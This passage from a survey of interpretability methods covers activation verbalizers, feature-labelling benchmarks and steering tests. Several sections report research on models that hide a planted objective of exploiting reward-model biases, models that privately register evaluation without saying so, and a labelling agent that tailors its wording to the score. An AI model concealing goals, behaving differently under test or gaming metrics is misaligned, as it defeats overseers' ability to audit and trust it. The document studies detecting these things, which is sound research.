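Anthropic ran some experiments of this kind. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 would complete the couplet with a starving rabbit. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the verbalizer's description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout, along with related words, and passed both versions through the reconstructor. They used the difference between the two outputs,

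$$\Delta = \hat h_{\text{edited}} - \hat h_{\text{original}}$$

as a direction in which to push the model's activation at the line break. About half the time this worked, and the model ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house". Some of the other completions were incoherent.

A second experiment used an edit that did not name the desired answer. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the descriptions did. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and pushed the activation to match, the model gave odd numbers more often. A random push of the same kind had less effect. The original behavior was fragile, and the researchers could not reliably reproduce it through Claude's public interface.

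Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured a belief that influenced the model's choice. Šekrst and Geld are more cautious, suggesting that the push may act like a new instruction that even numbers lose points, which would change the answer whatever the original state had been.

Both experiments also test the reconstructor more directly than the verbalizer. Someone who knew the first line of the couplet might guess "rabbit" without any access to the activation, and the reconstructor could still have turned a change from "rabbit" to "mouse" in that person's description into an effective push. Comparing the verbalizer's descriptions with such guesses would show how much the verbalizer gained from reading the activation.

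### Finding what the text does not reveal

Better evidence comes from cases where a reader of the text would have guessed wrong. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions referred to Russian well before the model wrote any, and often before the prompt contained a plausible clue. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. A verbalizer that described what a reader would expect from the text would have been unlikely to mention Russian.

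The descriptions also suggested that the model sometimes represented a situation as a test without saying so. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response if any description referred to being evaluated. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of responses counted, and on 7 of those 10 the model never expressed this awareness in writing. The method also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. Making test prompts more realistic generally lowered the share of responses counted, and pushing the model's activations toward or away from awareness of testing raised or lowered it as expected. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state follows these changes, but argue that it could represent how artificial a prompt looks rather than a belief about being tested.

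In Anthropic's largest test, an AI agent audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted objective. The model's training had included documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models, which score answers during training. The model had then learned to exploit most of these biases, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal why. The agent had to find the underlying cause of this behavior by talking to the model and using various tools.

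Agents with an autoencoder could succeed without access to the model's training data. Descriptions of the model's activations sometimes identified its odd behavior as a known bias of reward models, and a few mentioned the Oxford study. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help, because they revealed features for single habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea connecting them. The choice of layer mattered, since descriptions from an autoencoder trained on a later layer mentioned the habits but not the reward models.

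The autoencoder had trained only on general text, but its verbalizer began as a copy of the altered model and so had the planted knowledge in its own weights. The verbalizer might have named the Oxford study partly from that knowledge, in the way Li and colleagues describe. This hardly matters to an auditor, who learns the objective either way, but it makes the audit weaker evidence that the verbalizer read the objective from the activations.

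The Taboo models are a cleaner test, because a verbalizer trained on the original model can't have learned which secret word a fine-tuned copy was later taught. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and had a verbalizer describe the difference. This recovered the secret word for most of the models.

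Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to infer a blogger's age group, a book's period and an essay writer's native language, either from the full text or from descriptions of four to eight of its own activations. It did better with the descriptions for almost all of 32 phrasings of the question. Descriptions that only recovered the text could not have produced this advantage. The verbalizer may have learned during training to comment on style and period, which would make such clues easier to use, but the clues still had to come from the activations.

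The results were weaker for questions about why the model acted as it did. In one test, the descriptions had to show whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Performance improved early in training and then leveled off, and none of the changes to the method helped. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. They cite work in which several methods, including natural language autoencoders, predicted the effect of changing a prompt no better than a reader of the transcript did.

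In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that translating internal activity into text was proving tractable, and that tools for doing so were forming the basis of monitors Anthropic runs in production. Lindsey sees a growing need for such tools, partly because OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. But Anthropic's interpretability team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

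## Test features whose function defies expectation

The Taboo test was informative because nobody could have guessed the secret words from the prompts. Feature labels need a similar test built from *counterintuitive features*, meaning features whose measured function differs from what people would guess from the usual evidence. On other features, an explainer that just gives the explanation people would expect can do as well as a faithful one.

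### How to build the test

Researchers first have to find out what each feature does without relying on anyone's label. If they built the feature, they already know the rule they intended it to follow. For a natural feature, they have to run many kinds of text through the target model, including kinds that don't appear among the feature's top passages.

They then measure what people expect from the top passages alone, as in the two-rate comparison, and also ask those people to name the rule. A feature belongs in the test if most people name the same wrong rule, because scattered guesses would give an explainer no shared expectation to follow.

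The explainer then labels the features from the same passages, and the researchers score its labels on texts where the real rule and the popular guess disagree. For the hospital feature, these texts include a form about a boat, where the feature fires, and a sentence about a nurse, where it doesn't.

Someone who knows the rule should also check that the passages contain enough evidence for it, as the marked colons on the admission forms do. Alternatively, the explainer should be allowed to run its own experiments.

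### Forty ordinary and forty counterintuitive features

Suppose two explainers each label 40 ordinary features and 40 counterintuitive ones, with these invented results:

| Explainer | Ordinary features correct | Counterintuitive features correct | Wrong labels on counterintuitive features that match people's guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 32 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 3 of 10 |
| B | 32 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 33 of 36 |

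Explainer A does about equally well on features that match expectation and features that defy it. Its accuracy falls from 80% to 75%, and with only 40 features of each kind, chance could easily produce a gap that small. Explainer B's accuracy falls from 80% to 10%, which is far too much for chance. Its 36 wrong labels also match people's guesses, which suggests that it follows expectation rather than that it is confused.

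An ordinary evaluation would show little difference between these explainers. Suppose 50 of 1,000 natural features are counterintuitive. At the same rates, explainer A would label about 798 of the 1,000 correctly and explainer B about 765. A developer might reasonably choose B if it were cheaper.

### A control for difficulty

Another possible explanation for Explainer B's low score is that counterintuitive features are harder to label. Choosing features that people get wrong makes this likely, since people also make more mistakes on features with long, rare or obscure rules. Parkhamchuk and Payne describe a feature that fired on tokens ending in "u", which the explainer labelled "short substrings". They attribute this error to language models' trouble with patterns of letters. The wrong label is poor evidence of expectation-following because it isn't an obvious guess about the feature's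 theme.

The test therefore needs ordinary features that are as hard to label as the counterintuitive ones. Researchers could match the two sets on the length of the rule, how rarely the feature fires, and whether the rule concerns spelling, layout or meaning. If explainer B labelled only 6 of 40 matched features correctly, difficulty would account for nearly all of its poor performance on the counterintuitive ones. If it labelled 30 correctly, difficulty would account for little of it, and B's reliance on expectation would be the better explanation.

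Matching can miss the property that makes a feature hard to explain. A stricter control tests the same feature on altered passages. Researchers could replace the medical words on the admission forms with invented ones, such as "Blick tarn:" and "Sove:", and confirm that the feature still fires on the colons. If the explainer labels these passages "field names on a form" but the original ones "hospital admissions and patient records", it can recognize the layout, and the medical theme misled it. If it fails on both, the layout may be too hard for it to recognize.

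Invented words have a drawback too, because explainers were trained on little text like that. Real forms on many topics would read more naturally. But a mixture of boat, tax and hospital forms would also rule out the hospital label, so the explainer would have better evidence as well as less reason to guess that label.

### Artificial features with a known rule

Researchers can most easily know a feature's rule by writing it themselves. For its 2023 study, OpenAI made *neuron puzzles*, artificial activation patterns with known correct labels, and had one person solve them as a human baseline. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* later used 19 of these puzzles to compare five ways of showing activations to an explainer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote three labels per puzzle for each format. The paper then scored each label by its vector similarity to the correct one,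 where 1 is a perfect match.

Average similarity was 0.84 to 0.85 for GPT-3.5 and 0.86 to 0.87 for GPT-4. A similarity of 0.85 doesn't show that an explainer found the rule, because the same measure gave 0.82 to 0.85 when the study compared GPT-3.5's labels for randomly chosen GPT-2 XL neurons with OpenAI's labels, and most of those neurons have no good label. To look for expectation-following, researchers would also need to check whether the wrong answers matched the human solver's.

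Many artificial features follow rules that people would expect. Atkinson and Feucht describe a test of SASC, a labelling method that summarizes the phrases that most activate a unit. Each artificial unit measured how close a text was to a description such as "contains sarcasm". SASC recovered 88% of the descriptions, and about 67% when researchers restricted the text it could use or added a lot of noise. But a unit built to respond to sarcasm responds most to sarcastic text, so an explainer that gave the explanation people would expect should also do well on this test.

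*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) is a much larger benchmark that includes some rules that defy expectation. It has more than 2,000 functions, including 1,000 on numbers and 1,000 on strings of letters. Others act on words and return either a number for how strongly a word relates to a concept or a fact, such as a country's capital. The explainer can't look inside a function, but an explainer that is an agent can choose inputs, run the function on them and revise its description as results come in.

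Some of the factual functions have a hidden exception. One gives the capital of any country except those in South America, for which it returns "undefined". An explainer that tested Japan and Mexico and then relied on general knowledge would describe this function as "gives a country's capital". That description is correct except for South American countries such as Peru.

FIND's scoring penalizes such a mistake only lightly. A judge model reads the explainer's description and picks which of three examples fits it, ten times per function. For functions with a hidden exception, only two of the ten questions involve the exception, so the description "gives a country's capital" could still score 80%, or more if the judge guesses well. Reporting those two questions separately would turn this part of FIND into a test of whether explainers follow their expectations. The test would also need a control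 for complexity, because Schwettmann and colleagues found that complex functions are usually harder to describe than simple ones. One possible control is a function that gives a country's capital and returns "undefined" for anything that isn't a country, since that rule also has two parts but both are easy to guess.

GPT-4 was the best of the four explainers they tested. With no examples to start from, the GPT-4 agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Its scores on the functions that act on words depended on the evidence it had:

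| Evidence available to GPT-4 | Related concept | Factual relation |
|---|---|---|
| Its own experiments | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Ten fixed examples | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Ten fixed examples, then its own experiments | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Experiments helped much less when the agent had to guess where to begin. Agents tended to start with words like "apple", "dog" and "car", which don't help identify a function that responds to spiders or *The New York Times*. For the concept functions, two of the ten fixed examples came from a list people had written for the right concept, so people had already done the hardest part of the search.

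The transcripts show two ways a model's expectations can go uncorrected when it is given a function to test. Llama 2 often made up the function's output without running it, so its descriptions could only reflect what it already believed. GPT-4 ran its tests but didn't always use the results. On a function for road transport, it got 0.98 for "car" and "bus" and only 0.13 for "train", yet its final description was "ground transportation vehicles", which would include trains. These are 2023 models, and current ones would probably do much better, but the same checks would apply to them.

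The concept functions have a weakness as a test of faithfulness because they depend on a language model's judgments about human concepts, and an explainer trained on similar text would probably make similar judgments. Schwettmann and colleagues built the functions by asking the language model Vicuna-13B whether each word was related to the concept. The model followed the instruction well, giving related words an average of 0.85 and unrelated ones 0.08.

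### Models trained to contain a known mechanism

Training a network to follow a rule gives a more realistic test than writing the rule directly. FIND includes small two-layer networks that Schwettmann and colleagues trained to imitate mathematical functions. They used training inputs between −100 and 100 and test inputs between −128 and 128. Outside the training range, a network may behave quite differently from the function it imitates. Researchers who train a mechanism into a model therefore need to measure what the model learned, or they may mark an accurate description of its behavior as wrong.

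Large language models with planted behavior, such as the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with the hidden objective, are closer to the models people want to understand. But researchers who know the planted behavior don't necessarily know the rule any one feature follows. Before using such a model to test labels, they would have to find features involved in the behavior and determine by experiment when each one fires.

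### Natural features that look different in other text

Natural features avoid the artificiality of planted ones, and the interpretability illusion in BERT suggests a way to find counterintuitive ones. Neuron 221 in BERT seemed to be about songs, dates or pockets, depending on the collection of text. Researchers can look for more such features by asking separate groups of people to label each feature from different collections, then keeping the features on which the groups disagree.

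Bolukbasi and colleagues also measured whether word patterns held across collections. For each neuron, they divided a collection's sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. In any one collection, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It happened in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs, so most patterns found in one collection did not hold in all four.

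In the Quora collection, the 1% of sentences furthest from the rest filled 48% of the places in neurons' top-ten lists. One question about a Dr. Dre lyric was a top sentence for 56 neurons. An annotator might describe the odd sentence rather than the neuron. The illusion persisted when the researchers removed these outliers, so the outliers can't be its only cause.

Some of the disagreement between collections may arise because their passages activate the neuron to different degrees. In 62% of comparisons between two collections, all ten top activations in one were higher than all ten in the other. One collection might then show the neuron's strong responses and the other its weak ones, and these often differ in language-model features too. Researchers who use this method should therefore compare passages with similar activations.

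The BERT study shows that people's guesses about neuron 221 conflict, but it doesn't give the correct label, and the neuron may not have a short one. Researchers could use the neuron to reject a label such as "the meaning of songs", but not to reward a correct one. A feature would be ready for the test only after further experiments had established its rule.

Features whose effects differ from their triggers are another natural source of test cases, at least for labels that make claims about effects. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that triggers and effects had different meanings in 70.7% of the autoencoder features for which they had reliable descriptions of both. Their example is a feature that fires on words about cats and promotes words like "cute" and "lovely". Someone who saw only the activating passages would probably expect it to promote more words about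 cats.

### Agents that search for counterexamples

Checking millions of features by hand is impractical, so researchers have built agents that look for inputs on which a label fails. In *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 proposes four labels for each feature, writes a text that should activate the feature if a label is right, and runs the text through the target model. Depending on the result, the agent accepts, rejects or revises the label, or tries another text.

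One feature was labeled "English negative contractions using n't". The agent tried "won't" and "don't", got no activation, and narrowed the label to "can't". Another label, about locks in multithreaded code, left unclear whether ordinary uses of "lock" counted. The agent tried a sentence about someone turning the lock on a door, got no activation, and revised the label to exclude ordinary uses.

Han and colleagues compared these labels with ones from Neuronpedia's pipeline on 120 features from three models. On average, 59% of new texts written from the agent's labels activated the feature, compared with 30% for Neuronpedia's. Accuracy at predicting activations on existing text rose less, from 64% to 71%, and didn't rise at all in one of the 12 combinations of model and layer. This gain may be smaller because ordinary text seldom contains the cases that the agent's experiments had settled.

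Writing texts that should activate a feature according to its label is a good way to find false alarms, as with "won't", but a poor way to find misses, because those lie outside the label. It can also overlook false alarms. In Pepper and colleagues' test, for example, the agent could work from the hospital label and write another admission form, which would not expose the mistake, instead of hospital prose, which would.

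Liu and colleagues' agent, DAFI, tests a feature's label by writing some texts that fit it and also some that are close in meaning but fall just outside it, which should *not* activate the feature. The *input score* is the harmonic mean of *A*, the share of fitting texts that activate the feature, and *B*, the share of near misses that don't.

A label that fits nearly everything is likely to lower *A*, and one that is too narrow will lower *B*. DAFI's labels scored 91.4% on 100 features, compared with 78.3% for SAGE's. Part of that lead may arise because DAFI receives this score as feedback and has up to ten rounds to improve it.

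Choosing near misses that are "close in meaning" also has limits. For the hospital label, DAFI might write a vet's notes or a pharmacy receipt. If DAFI happened to lay these out as forms, the feature would fire and expose the error. A boat form is unlikely to come up, because it resembles an admission form only in layout. Agents should therefore also write texts that keep the layout, wording or language of the top passages but change the topic.

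DAFI has one tool that doesn't depend on anyone's idea of what is relevant. It can put every token in the model's vocabulary into a short template, such as "The ___", and record which ones activate the feature. This can find tokens that nobody would have thought to try, but it can't uncover a rule about the layout of a form, because the texts are only two words long. When DAFI started from this evidence, its input score rose from 72.7% to 88.5% over the rounds of revision, compared with a rise from 82.1% to 91.4% when it started from Neuronpedia's passages.

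Testing rival labels against each other is a more direct way to find cases that decide between them. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built an agent that considers several labels at once. For each label, it writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 matched texts that shouldn't. *NeuronScope* (2026) takes a related approach to neurons with several meanings. It groups their activations by meaning and refines a description of each group.

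One of Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's features closely resembles the hospital case. Its original label described expressions of knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting. The agent found that the main trigger was informal French. The revised labels all include this, but they also still include technology or online troubleshooting. Checking whether that topic matters would require testing the feature on informal French about something else, such as cooking.

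They report that one of the revised labels beat the original for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But each original competed against up to four revisions. With four revisions, one of them would come first 80% of the time by chance if all five labels were equally good. That rate would be lower with fewer revisions, so the results don't rule out real gains, but they are weak evidence for them. Comparing each original with one revision chosen in advance would give much clearer evidence.

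Parkhamchuk and Payne found no average gain from an agent that could write negative examples, pairs of texts that differ in one respect, and texts designed to break its current label. In one of its clear successes, the agent found that sentences about music videos didn't activate a feature, which showed that the feature responded to recorded evidence and not to "video" in general. But over 27 features, the agent's labels averaged 81.6% on three automated scores, slightly below the 83.8% of EleutherAI's ordinary pipeline.

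Human experts tested the features with their own prompts and by steering the model, but their labels averaged only 67.6%. For one feature, the ordinary pipeline's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection, while an expert's label that also covered "thus far" and "to date" scored 59%. Parkhamchuk and Payne believe the experts' labels were more accurate and that the simulator model had trouble applying the qualifications in them. They also suspect that many features have no tidy description.

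The agent learned to tailor its labels to the scores. In one run, it tested four theories about a feature, then reworded its label 45 times to gain 2%. Its labels also became more like the ordinary pipeline's as its developers adjusted its instructions. This is a reason to score agents on counterintuitive features, where they can do well only by finding the unexpected case.

### Features nobody recognizes, and tests that become familiar

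People can add a counterintuitive feature to the test only after learning what it does. The test therefore leaves out features that nobody understands, where people's expectations may be most wrong. An explainer could pass by predicting what a careful researcher would conclude and still fail on those features, much as Christiano and colleagues' reporter could simulate a better-informed person. Broad automatic searches, like DAFI's run through the vocabulary, may help by finding surprising activity before anyone has a theory about it, but someone still has to work out the rule before using the feature to score labels.

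Planted features may also be too neat. "Every country except those in South America" states the rule and its exception in one short phrase. Natural features often have noisy weak activity and several loosely related triggers. An explainer might do well on planted exceptions because they are easy to state, or badly on natural features because no short label would be right. Testing both kinds would help, and a large difference in results would be a reason not to rely on planted features alone.

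Published tests also lose value as later models train on them. FIND's functions and code have been public since 2023, so a current explainer may have seen both the functions and their answers. Researchers can use the same code to generate new functions, so that a model can't recall specific answers. But a model that has seen many rules of the form "all countries except those in Asia" may learn to look for an exception whenever it is tested.

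Practice on one family of features can have a large effect. DAFI stores lessons from successful revisions and reuses them, which raised the share of new features on which it met all its criteria from 58% to 92%. The lessons also helped on a different model, so at least some of the improvement was general. An explainer that had only learned to expect tricks would tend to invent exceptions for ordinary features, and these errors would show up on the 40 ordinary features in the test. Keeping some features private and replacing them regularly would make it harder for developers to train for the test, even by accident.

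## What interventions on a feature can show about its label

Running new text through the target model shows when a feature fires, but not how the rest of the model uses it. To test that, researchers change the feature while the model is running and compare the output with the model's normal output. The result comes from the target model, so it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the label. Someone who has read a page of admission forms can guess what the hospital feature means, but that guess doesn't affect what the model writes when researchers turn the feature up.

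### Ablation, steering and swapping

*Ablation* sets a feature's activation to zero. *Steering* adds a chosen amount *c* of the feature's direction, whether or not the feature was active, and a negative *c* pushes the other way. *Swapping* gives the feature the activation it has on another text. If *x* is the model's internal state on the first text and *x*′ its state on the second, the three changes are:

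$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{ablation:}\quad & x - f_i(x)\,d_i \\
\text{steering:}\quad & x + c\,d_i \\
\text{swapping:}\quad & x + \left(f_i(x') - f_i(x)\right) d_i
\end{aligned}
$$

Swapping is activation patching limited to one or a few features. Some explainers train on the results of such experiments, which can also be used to test an existing label.

Some researchers make the change by encoding the state with the autoencoder, editing one activation and decoding the result. The decoded state also lacks whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, which could change the output even without the edit. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) therefore uses a baseline run that encodes and decodes the state without editing it.

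To test a label this way, researchers first have to work out what it predicts. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) gives a simple case, in which turning up a feature for "references to Paris" should produce more references to Paris. If the hospital feature's label described its effects as well as its inputs, the two candidate labels would lead to different predictions:

| Change | Prediction from "field names on a form" | Prediction from "hospital admissions and patient records" |
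|---|---|---|
| Ablate the feature on a boat form | The model gets worse at filling in the fields | Little or no change |
| Steer with the feature during a travel diary | Field names, short entries and line breaks | Doctors, wards and patients |

Ablating the feature in a story about a hospital would add nothing, because the feature is already silent there.

Researchers should write down the predictions before running the test. Otherwise, if steering turned the diary into form fields such as "Name of ship:" and "Date of sailing:", a defender of the hospital label could point out that patients fill in forms too.

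### From Austin to Sacramento

The best-known swap is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin, or it might first identify the state as Texas. The researchers found a group of active features that they labelled "Texas", then replaced "Dallas" with "Oakland" and found a corresponding group for California. When they suppressed the Texas group and activated the California group in the original sentence, the model's output changed to "Sacramento".

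The researchers had chosen the labels before measuring the effect of any change. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the features for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for saying a capital made the model give answers that weren't capitals.

Šekrst and Geld consider this kind of test direct evidence of faithfulness because the result could have contradicted the claim about what the state was doing. The result is good evidence that the answer depended at least partly on an intermediate step, although Lindsey and colleagues also found signs of a shortcut alongside that step.

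The swap is weaker evidence about what the two groups mean, because the result would have been the same if they had stood for "the answer is Austin" and "the answer is Sacramento". Repeating the swap on a question about the state's largest city would distinguish these labels. If the features represent states, the answer should change from Houston to Los Angeles, whereas features for the answers would still favor Sacramento. The researchers had identified separate features for saying "Austin", which makes the rival label less likely.

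People would also expect the label "Texas", so a faithful explainer and one that follows people's expectations would both pass. The case is also a selected success, and Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their method on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Huang and colleagues' two modes

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested GPT-4's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL in two ways.

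Their *observational mode* treats a label as the claim that a neuron activates on all text that fits the label and on no other text. They tested 300 neurons whose labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8. They had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words that fit each label, to find cases where the neuron should have activated but didn't. They also searched a large collection for words that activated the neuron but didn't fit its label. On average, the neurons failed to activate on about a third of the text that fit their labels (a precision of 0.64), and half of the text that activated them didn't fit (a recall of 0.50).

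The average F1 was 0.56, compared with 0 for labels paired with random neurons, so the labels contained real information. But some errors look like mistakes a casual reader would make. GPT-4 labelled one neuron "days of the week", but the neuron also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and the label wrongly predicted firing on days that didn't follow "on". Another neuron, labelled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", responded about as strongly to words like "major" and "drastic".

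Their *intervention mode* treats the label as a claim that the neuron carries the named concept to the rest of the model. Suppose the label is "years" and the prompt is "The year after 2023 is", which the model should complete with 2024. The researchers replace the neuron's activation with the one it has on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron does carry the year, the answer should change to 2001. The score is the percentage of swaps that produce the expected output, so nobody has to judge whether the output seems to be about years.

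Huang and colleagues applied this to groups of neurons with similar labels, such as numbers, verbs and locations, using tasks that GPT-2 XL already solved. Each task had 256 pairs of texts. They ranked the neurons in a layer by how confidently GPT-4 had assigned them the concept, swapped a given percentage from the top of the ranking, and compared the result with two other ways of choosing neurons:

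| How the researchers chose the neurons | Causal effect |
|---|---|
| At random | Lowest |
| By GPT-4's labels | About the same as random, except for somewhat larger effects with numbers |
| By how well each neuron's activity tracked the concept | Much higher than either |

Using the labels to choose which neurons to edit usually worked about as well as choosing at random. But in the first layer, the 20% of neurons whose activity best tracked the concept accounted for about 80% of the effect. That ranking had the advantage of using activity on the test inputs, but its success suggests that the labels left out information present in the activations.

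The researchers found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behavior as expected. They admit that some other task might have worked, though each failure makes that less likely. They tested only GPT-4's labels from 2023 and a small model whose concepts may be spread over many neurons, so we can't tell from this result how well current labels for autoencoder features would do.

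### Labels drawn from a feature's effects

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that researchers often describe correlational evidence in causal language. When labelling features, they can avoid this by giving the explainer evidence about the feature's effects before it writes the label.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues used two methods to find the tokens a feature affects. One multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix the model uses to score possible next tokens, and lists the tokens that score highest. The other amplifies the feature while the model processes random text, and lists the tokens whose scores change most. The explainer writes a label from either list. Only the second method is an intervention, but the first takes less compute and gave similar labels.

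To test a label, they had the target model continue three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", while steering the feature at four strengths. They did the same with two random features, which gave three sets of 12 texts. A judge model then read the label and picked the set that matched it. Guessing would be right a third of the time. For one group of features in Gemma 2, the judge was right only 49.2% of the time with labels from activating passages and 56.5% with labels from the first list. *SAEExplainer* has since used the same kind of test.

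Labels from inputs and labels from effects can differ and still both be right. Gur-Arieh and colleagues read both labels for 100 features, considering only labels that had passed the corresponding tests:

| How the two labels compared | Share of features |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| They described different aspects that fit together | 23% |
| The label from effects was more general | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

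One feature had an input label about political events and milestones, and an output label about measures of time such as days and weeks. If steering with this feature produced text about weekends, that would count against "political events" as a description of what the feature does, but not as a description of when it fires.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that features in Gemma 2 tend to be informative about either inputs or outputs, but seldom both. Features in early layers mostly track input, while those in later layers more often drive output. Selecting features by their effects on output made steering two to three times as successful.

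One early-layer feature described by Arad and colleagues fires on the word "primary". Weak and medium steering had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school". "School" often follows "primary", and Arad and colleagues note that the model wrote as if it had just read "primary". A feature that records the previous word should affect what comes next, but it won't necessarily produce the same word again. A researcher who had predicted more uses of "primary" would therefore have rejected a label that may have been correct.

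Paulo and colleagues describe the opposite case, a feature that makes the model write words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of inputs. Their *intervention score* measures how much more probable a label *z* becomes to a language model after it reads steered text rather than ordinary text:

$$S = \text{average of } \log p(z \mid \text{steered text}) - \text{average of } \log p(z \mid \text{ordinary text})$$

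Taking the difference stops a label from scoring well just because its wording is common. Real labels scored higher than labels assigned to the wrong features, as they should. These scores were slightly negatively correlated with fuzzing scores, so a feature that is hard to label from its inputs may be easier to label from its effects.

Steering with a feature can also fail to produce the concept that the feature is active on. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), AI agents had to find features for given concepts. The features that Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and two other models picked for Portuguese were active on Portuguese text, but steering with them did not produce Portuguese on any of six prompts.

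### When removing a feature changes little

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, proposes doing the whole investigation in five stages:

1. State in advance what would count as a finding.
2. Extract candidate features.
3. Test them by intervention.
4. Repeat the tests under changed conditions.
5. Measure how well the features work as monitors alongside other safeguards.

The demonstration used GPT-2 small and sentences like "When Mary and Tom went to the beach, Tom gave a book to", which should end with "Mary". For each of 16 names, an autoencoder had a feature that fired strongly when that name was the answer. "Mary is the recipient" would seem a safe label for the Mary feature.

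The correct name's lead averaged 3.7 logits (the model's raw scores for tokens). Ablating a feature reduced that lead by about 0.7 logits on sentences where the feature's own name was the answer, and had almost no effect on other sentences. With 15 such features ablated at once, the model was still right on 98% of sentences. The features contributed to the answer but were not necessary for it, which was one of three outcomes Munigety had listed beforehand.

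If a model has several routes to an answer, suppressing one feature can therefore have no visible effect even when that feature contributes. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found this with three features in a small Qwen model, labelled for philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimers and wonder. Suppressing any one of them left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. Suppressing all three at the same setting sometimes left the outline of a recipe with meaningless codes in place of its content. This happened in 7 of 72 responses, and in none of 360 when the researchers suppressed comparable sets of three other features. Nothing in the labels suggested that the features helped to fill in recipes. A single ablation with no effect is thus weak evidence against a causal label until researchers have also suppressed related features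 together.

Munigety also found that the features that most clearly distinguished the answer from the other name tended to have smaller effects when ablated. With only ten features, the correlation of −0.56 could easily be due to chance. A more informative result is that when the sentences were reworded, the features kept firing, but the average effect of ablating them fell by more than half. A label can therefore correctly describe the inputs that activate a feature in new text even though the feature has much less of the causal effect that the label claims.

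### Matching outputs to rival labels

In the Texas test, the output was one word and the right answer was known beforehand. When steering produces prose, someone usually has to decide whether it fits the label, and their expectations can again influence the result. For example, a judge who has read the label "hospital admissions and patient records" may accept a page of "Name:", "Date:" and "Signed:" because hospitals use such pages.

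*Blind matching* makes this harder. The judge reads a steered text without knowing which feature produced it, and chooses among several labels without knowing where they came from. One should be the explainer's label, and another the label that most people gave after reading the top passages. A label from a related feature can serve as a decoy. With 30 texts steered by the hospital feature, the invented results might be:

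| Label | Times chosen |
|---|---|
| "Field names on a form" | 21 |
| "Hospital admissions and patient records" | 6 |
| "Names of drugs" | 3 |

A judge guessing at random would choose each label about ten times. The judge should have the option of "none of these", since otherwise they must choose the least bad label even when none fits. Mixing in texts steered by other features would show whether the judge favors one label regardless of the text.

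Gur-Arieh and colleagues' test does the reverse, giving a judge one label and three sets of text. The judge can't simply approve everything, but the alternative sets come from random features. If one set looked like admission forms and the other two were about football and taxes, the judge would easily match the hospital label to the first. The label would be seriously tested only against a rival label that fits the same text.

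Blind judges can still share the explainer's associations. For some labels, researchers can replace the judge with a count they specify in advance, such as the number of line breaks or medical words. A count can't capture every concept, but using one means that no judge can reinterpret the label after seeing the result.

### When steering goes too far

A feature can seem to pass a steering test because the steering was so strong that it disrupted the model. In Arad and colleagues' work, steering with a "hair" feature at a suitable strength produced a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair, while stronger steering produced only the word "hair", repeated. A judge who looked only for the concept might rate the repeated word higher.

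Paulo et al. and Gur-Arieh et al. set the strength of each intervention by how far it shifts the model's next-token probabilities. This prevents a label from scoring higher just because the intervention on its feature was stronger. It does not guarantee that the model's internal state stays within its normal range, so researchers should also test activations that the feature reaches on real text. They should report every strength they tried, because choosing the one whose results best fit the label would bias the test in the label's favor.

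Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen show that testing an intervention at a single strength can miss important effects. They labelled a feature in Gemma 2 2B as an AI self-disclaimer with comparisons to humans. On questions about the model's interests, 97% of its ordinary responses contained a disclaimer. Steering moderately against the feature lowered this to 61%, as the label would suggest. But every response also referred to the speaker as "we", up from 6%, while the text remained as varied as usual. Counting only disclaimers would have made the intervention look successful and missed this larger change.

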